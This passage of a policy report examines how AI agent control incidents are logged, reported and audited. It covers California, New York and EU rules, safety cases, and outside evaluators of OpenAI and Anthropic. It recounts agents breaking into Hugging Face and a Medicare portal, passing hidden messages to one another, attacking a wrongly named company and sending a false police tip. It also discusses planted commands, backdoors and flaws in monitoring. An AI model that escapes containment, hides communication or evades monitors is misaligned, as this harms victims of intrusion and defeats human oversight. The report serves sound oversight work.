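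| Google's Gemini, May | About four months to Google's confirmation | Gone | Available | Available |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | 182–242 days to detection | Gone | Gone | Available |

The Medicare case shows that a victim may have little time to save its logs. If the Australian portal had kept its logs for 90 days, they would have expired on 16 September, one day after OpenAI's notice reached the national cybersecurity centre.

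The true delays may be longer than these, because incidents are harder to find once the records are deleted. Anthropic could find its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. If another organisation had deleted its records in July, a similar incident there would probably not appear in any table.

A better starting point is how often an organisation searches its records. If it reviews every run every 90 days and needs 30 days to finish the review and notify anyone affected, it needs at least 120 days of logs. If the first review misses an incident, as Anthropic's did, the organisation needs another 90 days of logs for the second, making 210 days in total, which is longer than six months.

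Keeping logs for one year would cover every case in the table and leave some margin. The US federal baseline is a reasonable model: agencies can search logs immediately for six months and retrieve them from cheaper storage for a year. Storing an agent's own records need not be expensive. An organisation with 10,000 runs a day and two megabytes of text per run would accumulate about 7.3 terabytes in a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much would cost about $146 a month. Full copies of network traffic can be far larger, and keeping everything searchable costs more, so the regulator could set a shorter period for both.

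### Preserving evidence after an incident

Once an organisation discovers an incident, it should stop deleting records until the investigation ends, whatever the normal retention period. National Law Review reports that the October practices extend beyond logs to model weights, intermediate versions saved during training, test environments, network records and refused tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them.

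A transcript shows what a model did once, but an investigator may also want to know what it would do if run again. Participants in a NIST workshop noted that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov. Restarting the model with one piece of evidence changed, as Anthropic did, requires the weights as well as the full transcript. Anthropic could not have learned from the logs alone that Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

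Nobody can run such an experiment on an early version of a model, like the one in Anthropic's fourth incident, if the developer discards it when releasing the finished model. A large developer can afford the storage. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes two terabytes, and 100 saved versions would cost about $4,000 a month at the price above. Security is a bigger concern, because a thief could steal the weights from any copy.

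Preservation can also conflict with repair. The practices tell organisations to rebuild compromised machines, and to use single-use machines where possible, but either measure can destroy evidence. A sound order of work would be:

1. Stop automatic deletion for the affected run and for every run that shared a server, credential or test with it.
2. Disconnect the affected machines and copy their disks and memory before anyone rebuilds them.
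3. Save the exact model, harness, container and tool settings, and record a hash of each copy.
4. Ask the owners of other systems the agent reached to keep their logs as well. This request need not wait until the organisation understands what happened.

Even a perfect copy of the organisation's own machines would not include the internet the agent used, so the log of what each site returned may be the only record of that part of the environment. Anthropic is cautious about the results of its simulated Mythos 5 exercise because the newer models' output correctly described the environment as simulated.

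### When a law or contract requires deletion

Prompts, outputs and tool records can contain medical details, business secrets and messages from people who never chose to use an agent. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop saw a tension between preserving these records and protecting the information in them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for their stated purpose. A company that is legally required to keep logs has a clear reason to store the data. The operator of an invoice agent has no such duty under the AI Act, so it must justify each retention period itself, for example by its interest in security.

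Some AI suppliers also offer zero-retention contracts, under which they do not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. A later order to preserve evidence cannot recover this data from the supplier. In 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because it had no stored data from them.

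The supplier and the customer can divide the record. The supplier keeps the time, tool, destination and a hash of the contents, while the customer keeps the contents. If the customer later produces a document, the hash shows whether it is the one the agent sent. An ordinary hash can reveal a short item such as an email address, because anyone can hash likely addresses and look for a match. The hash therefore needs a secret key, which an independent party could hold.

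Encryption can also make a run's contents unreadable without breaking a tamper-evident log. The software encrypts each run's contents with a separate key and computes the hash chain from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the organisation destroys every copy of that run's key. Nobody can then read the contents, but the chain remains intact, so an auditor can still verify that nobody removed an entry.

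Another option is a zero-retention contract with an exception for runs that trigger an alert, which the supplier would keep for investigators. The exception helps only if the alert comes before the supplier discards the run.

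## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Logs let an organisation reconstruct what its agent did, but outsiders usually find out only if somebody reports it. A reporting rule must define which events count, name a recipient and set a deadline. Lawmakers have set deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. The definitions matter more for the incidents of 2026, because most of them would not clearly have triggered any of the laws.

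### Control incidents and near misses

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident by what the agent did, whether or not it caused damage. According to The Vanguard USA, an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach limits the operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, on the task or on human oversight. A near miss is an event that creates only a foreseeable or imminent risk of such actions.

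The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* treats AISI's incident as a near miss because investigators found no resulting harm. Under the agencies' wording, it was probably a full control incident, since the agent was already acting outside its task when it used false identities to pressure a real maintainer. A better example of a near miss occurred on 8 May, when an OpenAI agent tried and failed to make the package server fetch its missing files.

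US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security rules. National Law Review distinguishes these incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. Earlier federal work concentrated on AI as the target. For example, SecurityWeek describes a CISA exercise for more than 50 experts on threats to AI systems and the information stored on them.

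The two categories overlap. The intrusion into Hugging Face was a control incident for OpenAI and an ordinary break-in for Hugging Face. But the agencies' examples of control incidents also include moving machinery without authority, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July would qualify if nobody had instructed the model to send it. A rule limited to cybersecurity would have missed the tip because it involved no break-in.

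How an organisation classifies an event can determine whether outsiders learn of it. *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a security vendor's comment in Global Security Mag, describes agents that had built a lasting, unauthorised communication channel. According to the comment, OpenAI first classed the event as misalignment, not a security incident, so it became public only when researchers published their findings.

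The new definition is also open to dispute. In Anthropic's first incident, Claude attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. A lawyer could argue that Claude had been instructed to attack a company of that name, although the instruction plainly meant the fictional one. In the Medicare case, the agent got round a block that the Australian government had imposed, but the definition refers to limits imposed by the operator, so the event counts only if OpenAI had at least implicitly forbidden its agent to get round other people's blocks. Raftari's proposed list of authorised targets and actions would settle both cases.

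### Instructions planted by an outsider

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If an agent obeys a command that a criminal hid in a web page, the criminal directed it, so the agencies do not count the result as a control incident. They treat a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has built into it, the same way.

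These cases should be separated because they need different responses. After an injected prompt, responders look for the attacker and the planted text, and other organisations need to know what to block. After an uninstructed action, the developer has to examine the model's training and the limits on its task, since there is no attacker to find.

Critics reply that responders cannot tell the difference in time. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. In that article, a BeyondTrust expert argues that an agent's intent is usually unknown during an incident, when investigators have only an identity, its permissions and a record of actions. The definition depends on instructions rather than intent, and a log of everything the agent read may contain the planted command. But a web-browsing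 agent may have read thousands of pages, and finding the one with the command can take days.

The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another make the definition even harder to apply. If one agent broke into a system because another agent's note suggested it, the agent that wrote the note might count as an adversarial source, and the break-in would then fall outside the definition. The agencies probably did not intend this, since they refer to actions by "one or more" agents, which suggests treating the group as a single source.

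TechRadar lists the exclusion among the guidance's blind spots. The victim suffers the same intrusion whatever the cause, so a reporting law would be better if it based the duty to report on the effect. The organisation would report that an agent had crossed a boundary and add the cause once it was known. Investigators could still use the agencies' distinction, but nobody could delay a report because the cause was uncertain.

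### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

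A model that evades its developer's control can pose a catastrophic risk under the law (Mayer Brown, 2025), but the high threshold of casualties or damage still applies.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems. These are events that lead directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out.

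| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
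| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days from awareness for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2, 10 or 15 for other harms |

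None of these deadlines starts when the incident occurs. California's 15 days start with "discovering the critical safety incident", in the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces. New York's text, in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, is stricter because the clock can start before the developer has reached a conclusion. The text joins its two starting points with "or" and doesn't say that the earlier one applies, but any other reading would let a developer postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion.

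The deadlines reflect political bargaining as well as judgments about risk. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 allowed 15 days. Developers now face a different deadline in each state, and Illinois's SB 315 may add another. A bill in the US Senate would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. New York's new office could reduce the duplication, because it can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative reporting standard, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The October practices would be a poor substitute because they are voluntary.

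### The deadlines applied to two incidents

The table applies each of these deadlines to the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, whether or not they meet the law's definition. It also includes a deadline from *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which would have AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. For Hugging Face, the table counts from both 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators made the connection, and 27 June, when responders learned that agents were using the package server to reach other machines.

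| Deadline | Hugging Face, from 20 July | Hugging Face, from 27 June | Medicare, from discovery in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 21 July | 28 June | 2 August to 1 September |
| 72 hours (New York) | 23 July | 30 June | 4 August to 3 September |
| 5 days (EU code) | 25 July | 2 July | 6 August to 5 September |
| 15 days (California) | 4 August | 12 July | 16 August to 15 September |

OpenAI was in touch with Hugging Face on 20 July and published its account the next day, so none of the deadlines in the first column would have made it report sooner. In the second column, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion began, while a 15-day deadline would not have required one until the second day of the intrusion. Nobody can know whether an official who received the earlier report would have done more than OpenAI's own staff did. The law would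 also have to specify whether a company counts as knowing about an incident when its on-call staff know, or only when its senior leaders do.

OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September. That would have missed the 24-hour, 72-hour and five-day deadlines on any possible date of discovery, and would have met the 15-day deadline only if OpenAI found the activity on or after 26 August. But even the shortest deadline would have left Australia uninformed for most of the summer. The delay has two parts:

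time until notice = time to discover + time to report

A deadline that runs from discovery limits only the time between discovery and reporting. In the Medicare case, discovery took 44 to 74 days and reporting took another 10 to 40. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the total from 84 days to between 47 and 77. It would not have sped up notification for the organisations that Anthropic notified within three days.

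Starting the reporting deadline at the event would push organisations to find incidents sooner, but it would also discourage them from searching old records, because an organisation that found a break-in from six months earlier would already be in breach. A separate duty to look for incidents avoids this. If a rule required an organisation to review every run within 30 days and report any incident within 72 hours of finding it, notice would arrive at most 33 days after the event. Australia would have heard by 21 July, provided that the review caught the intrusion.

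The exercise assumed that every event counted. On a plausible reading of the definitions, many would not:

| Event | US control incident | California's critical safety incident | Serious incident under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Yes | Only if their hidden messages count as deceiving OpenAI and show a higher catastrophic risk | Probably, as a cyberattack |
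| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | Yes, if OpenAI's limits implicitly ruled it out | No | Unclear, because the breach may not be "serious" |
| Claude attacks a company with the target's name | Probably | No | Possibly |
| An agent under test at AISI offers malicious code to a real project | Yes | No | Probably not, because the attempt failed |
| An Anthropic model sends the police a false tip | Yes, if uninstructed and significant | No | Probably not |
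| A hypothetical invoice agent obeys a hidden command and pays a thief | No | No | Only if the harm is serious |

New York's definitions are similar to California's and would probably give the same results. Article 73 would cover none of these events, because none involves a system on the high-risk list.

California requires some reporting even when no incident has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A summary that discussed the misuse of the package server in May could have reached the state before July, although the law does not require that much detail.

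### Victims, groups of agents and near misses

None of the four rules requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI would have reported it to an office in California, and Australia would have depended on that office to pass on the news. Data-protection laws often require an organisation to warn its customers when data it holds is stolen, but it cannot do so until it knows about the theft.

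A delay in reporting also leaves stolen credentials usable. Lebanon24 reports that OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service in October that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been exposed. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

Under the October practices, organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. A law could make this compulsory and require the reporter to reach a person. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia was delayed by five days because it was emailed to a public mailbox. TechRadar advises potential victims to publish a contact for these notices, write notification terms into every contract for an agent, and report what they find as an ordinary cybersecurity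 incident.

Victims can report events themselves in New York, where the new office must accept reports from the public. However, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, each report must explain why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. Hugging Face would have struggled to do this in July, before it knew who its intruder was.

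Incidents that involve several agents are harder to assign, because each operator may be able to report truthfully that its own system worked as designed. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one failure at one moment. The paper cites pricing algorithms in the German fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, without any agreement between the sellers. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, trading systems set off one another's sales, and shares briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars in value.

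They also describe an attacker who split a cyber operation into innocuous tasks for Claude, so that no single task looked like an incident. They want the guidelines to recognise harm from interactions and from many small events, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a confidential way to report. The Commission could do much of this by interpreting the Act, since it already covers harm that a system "indirectly" leads to.

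The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues in a submission to NIST that monitoring each agent separately cannot detect effects that arise from interactions between agents. It cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where these interactions produced a new "religion" and new malware that no designer had intended. The argument is persuasive for separate monitors, but whoever runs a shared service can see all the traffic on it. A reporting duty could therefore fall on the operator of the shared service, such as a network, marketplace or package server, as well as on each agent's operator.

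Near misses fall outside all four rules unless they meet one of the definitions of an incident. The October practices invite organisations to share them voluntarily with NIST's AI centre and NSA's security centre, and to explain the unsanctioned action as well as any system it compromised. The 2025 proposal for an incident regime would go further by requiring a provider to write a "national security case", a form of safety case, before deploying a system, and to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. If OpenAI had written one for its test environment, one claim would have been that the package server only supplied packages. Agents disproved that claim on 26 May, so a report would have been due on 27 May, 45 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

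Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record for control incidents and near misses alike. It would contain:

- the agent's assignment and tools
- what the agent attempted or completed beyond the assignment
- the evidence for classifying the event
- how people detected and contained it
- any effect on third parties
- the conditions under which work resumed

The record would keep observed behaviour separate from guesses about what the agent intended. For the event of 8 May, it would have listed the missing task files and the failed request to the package server, and stated that nothing outside was affected. A reader who compared it with the record of a note another agent wrote four days later might have seen that agents were starting to use the server to communicate.

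### Objections to wider reporting

A company that reports a near miss creates evidence that could be used against it. National Law Review warns that the October practices do not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications with a lawyer out of court. It advises companies to run their investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Doing so is prudent for the company but could keep the findings from others who need them.

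A reporting scheme for AI agents could protect prompt reports of near misses, as aviation does in the United States. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers, removed their names and published the lessons. The aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days, but crimes and accidents do not qualify. A scheme for AI agents could similarly exclude reports of actual break-ins, because victims may need that evidence to recover their losses. Individuals also need protection from retaliation. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees in safety roles who report a serious danger, but it may not cover an outside evaluator's staff.

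The second objection is that there would be too many reports. BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands requested by coding agents in four weeks, according to Lebanon24. If one command in 10,000 were a near miss, that group of agents alone would generate 128 reports, or more than four a day. An authority that received this many reports from every business would soon stop reading them. It could instead require individual reports only when an agent got past a control or was stopped only by the last remaining one, and accept monthly totals for the rest.

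Short deadlines can also produce poor reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warned against timelines that do not allow thorough analysis in a presentation to a NIST workshop (NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The EU code deals with this by allowing a brief initial report, then requiring updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An early notice of a few lines would have been enough for Services Australia to save its logs.

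Publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in software that other companies also used, so the supplier needed the details at once and the public needed them later. Eurasia Review recommends confidential technical reports alongside public summaries of what happened, its consequences and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. A regulator could stop companies from hiding too much by borrowing from New York's rules on published safety documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers may redact sensitive parts, but must describe and justify the redactions where possible, and must keep the full text for five years.

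Cost is also a concern for small laboratories. Eurasia Review suggests common templates and shared evaluation facilities, which would reduce that cost without exempting anyone.

### Voluntary sharing and NIST's plans

Developers already share some information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum runs channels for sharing information about weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking. The Forum distinguishes this continuous exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after an event, and it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

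The scheme could warn developers quickly, but an agent that leaves its task does not clearly fit any of the three categories. Victims such as Services Australia are also not part of the exchange. The Forum cautions lawmakers against rules that accidentally make sharing information trigger a duty to report. If a tentative message to other developers could count as proof of "discovery", a company's lawyers might advise against sending it. A law could state that sharing a suspicion does not by itself start the reporting period, although the facts behind the suspicion still might.

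NIST is working on common terms and formats. The White House's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), asks the government to build AI into existing incident response doctrine. More than 400 people took part in the resulting workshop in May, and ExecutiveGov reports that their recommendations included common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents. MeriTalk adds that NIST plans to study what AI incident reports should contain and to set up a standing community to exchange lessons and rehearse incidents. A separate group of organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents would discuss monitoring, containment and response.

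NIST is considering two parts for its incident-response handbook, one on cybersecurity incidents and one on other failures, but the boundary between them could be hard to maintain. In slides on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, McGregor separates accidents, attacks on AI systems and deliberate misuse, but notes that misuse becomes a security incident if a hosted model was supposed to refuse the request. A company unsure which part applied might report under neither, so both parts would need the same initial notice.

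NIST has set no deadlines for any of this, and the history of its handbook gives little reason to expect quick action. The 2012 edition stayed in force until 2025, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026).

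## Who checks that the requirements are met, and what follows if they are not?

An inspector can check for a control that a rule names, but under an outcome-based rule someone must judge whether the organisation's evidence supports the result it claims. This judgement is called assurance, and without it an outcome-based rule can hardly be enforced.

Before taking on work under ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past accounts, an auditor checks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao applies both tests to AI agents. If a law required "appropriate" containment, the criteria would be unsuitable because two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts from the same records. Auditors would also be unable to obtain the necessary evidence if a developer deleted its transcripts every week.

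### Five ways to check

The main forms of assurance differ in how much the checker can see. The last column of the table applies each form to OpenAI's package server as it was in June 2026, after agents had first used it to reach the internet.

| Form | What the checker sees | What the checker can conclude | What the checker might have learned about the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The organisation's own statement | The organisation has made a promise that others can hold it to | OpenAI assumed that the server only supplied packages |
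| Document audit | Policies, network diagrams and test reports | The organisation has a plan, and its paperwork is consistent | The containers had no direct internet connection |
| Independent testing | The system from the agent's position, for a limited time | Whether a tester of known skill could get out that week | The flaw, if the tester attacked the server itself |
| Embedded evaluation | Internal records, systems and staff, over weeks or months | Whether the organisation's practice matches its documents | The agents' messages and their earlier internet access |
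| Certification | Whatever the standard tells the auditor to examine | The system met a published standard on the date of the audit | The flaw, if the standard required an attack on shared services |

Self-declaration requires fewer resources than any other form of checking. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice. By that date its agents had already reached the internet. The framework may have described OpenAI's procedures accurately, but a self-declaration can't cover problems the company doesn't know about.

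A document audit can catch contradictions and missing plans, but it reveals less about conduct. Zhao notes that an agent's configuration shows only what it could do, so checking what it did requires the record of a run. Many of the documents are also too vague to audit. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, assessed twelve companies and gave them a median score of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

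The assessment found independent oversight largely absent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" even for serious decisions like pausing development, wording too weak for an outside auditor to find a company in breach. The assessment also uses "containment measures" to mean security controls that stop somebody from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. A company could in principle get a full score for these measures without promising anything about a test agent that breaks into another company's server.

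Independent testing produces better evidence, but that evidence goes out of date when the system changes. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI later said that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators have not verified the fixes, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the system has improved.

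### Turning an outcome into a safety case

Whichever form a regulator chooses, the checker needs to know how the evidence is supposed to show that the outcome has been met. A safety case explains this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries have used them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

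In a safety case for AI, the developer typically argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A case for containment relies on controls, so it has to hold for a model that is able and willing to escape.

For example, the claim that the coding agent with the package mirror cannot reach the public internet can be put in testable form as "For the next seven days, an agent that controls everything inside this container cannot cause data to reach the public internet." Four supporting claims would be enough to establish it if they were all true.

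| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data can leave the container only through the model server, the test server and the mirror | A map of routes, and probes measured at both ends | A route that nobody listed, such as domain-name lookups |
| 2. None of these servers can pass data to the internet | Attempts to make each server forward a request | A server that forwards data after the agent takes it over |
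| 3. The agent cannot change the network rules | A review of its credentials, and attempts to change the rules with them | A shared administrator credential |
| 4. If anybody else changes the rules, the run stops | A staged change, with the time taken to stop | A change that the checking software does not cover |

The argument combines four claims: data can leave only through one of three servers, none of those servers can pass it on, the agent cannot change this setup, and the run will stop if a colleague changes it by mistake. The conclusion depends on all four, so a reviewer who is 95% confident in each can be only about 81% confident in the conclusion (0.95⁴), if the doubts are independent. To be 95% confident overall, the reviewer would need nearly 99% confidence in each claim.

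This case would fail at claim 2. Suppose the team sent the mirror 2,000 requests for unapproved addresses and the mirror refused them all. That would show only how the mirror behaves while its own software is in control. The mirror still has an internet link for fetching new libraries, and an agent that exploited an unknown flaw in the software could control what the mirror sends over that link. The argument depends on the mirror being unable to reach unapproved addresses, which more refused requests would not show. OpenAI's replacement server had the same gap. The team could close it by removing the mirror's link and loading the libraries beforehand, because claim 2 would then depend on the network around the mirror instead of the mirror's software.

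A reviewer can look for such gaps by supposing that all the evidence is accurate and asking how the claim could still be false. Few people do this well with their own work. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the case as paperwork, and that the firm hired as independent adviser had not checked it properly.

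### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

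*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety of a training run. The documented case for the run covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check that the case is valid. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI carries out a plan to pause every affected run.

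The dissent report is the most useful part for containment, since a colleague with no stake in the run is more likely to ask what happens if the agent takes over the mirror. The vetoes are weaker than they sound, because everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He would count an attempt to break out as an incident even when the controls stop it. That would help auditors, because even a company whose containment held would have to record how often its agents tried to break out.

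Whether a pause rule works can depend on its wording. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This rule would not have stopped OpenAI's run on 27 June, because responders acknowledged the alert but let the run continue. A practice OpenAI announced in August would have worked better. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

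By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. It also said it now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the containment boundary. These are the right kinds of evidence for a containment case, but so far they consist of OpenAI's account of its own tests.

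### The arrangements of 2026

Lawmakers have only begun to require outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, so the first would come more than 17 months after the intrusion into Hugging Face. A yearly audit is also a poor check on containment if the auditor examines only the system in use that day, because a new set-up can fail quickly. Agents got through OpenAI's replacement server less than two days after it went into service. If a developer changes its set-up weekly, the auditor would do better to check whether the developer retested after each change than to test a single configuration thoroughly.

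Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 concern those who check AI developers and their systems. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. This protection would give companies strong reasons both to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed that auditors of AI systems enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report an auditor's misconduct. A state that adopted SB 813's certification scheme would have good reason to oversee certifiers in a similar way.

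The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company acts on them. The accord calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which is close to an outcome-based requirement for containment. But it does not appoint an auditor or specify how to test, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests.

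Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further in public two weeks earlier by pledging to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that followed differ a good deal, as the table shows. The details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

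| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six people with access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to and may request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
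| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, within agreed access. The two have not yet settled the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with pre-approved models, documents and researchers. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
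| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

The four tasks at OpenAI concern what a model is inclined to do and whether anyone would notice. Both are worth checking, but none of the tasks focuses on escaping the sandbox, which leaves verified containment to OpenAI's own testers. Thezvi makes a related criticism that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR's work at Anthropic does cover that company's practices.

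Businesses that deploy agents can instead use AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents developed with input from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. According to an opinion article in Observer, independent auditors verify compliance and insurers base policies on the standard. A certificate lets a retailer compare two suppliers without hiring a security team, but it applies to the agent as the supplier set it up. If the retailer then gives the agent a credential for its whole accounting system, the retailer's set-up needs checking too.

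Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. If it published a method for testing containment, it could fill the gap the accord leaves, although it would be judging the companies that founded it.

### Who pays the auditor?

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may lose its access, and there are few other frontier companies to evaluate. Evaluators and the companies they assess can also have overlapping commercial interests. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

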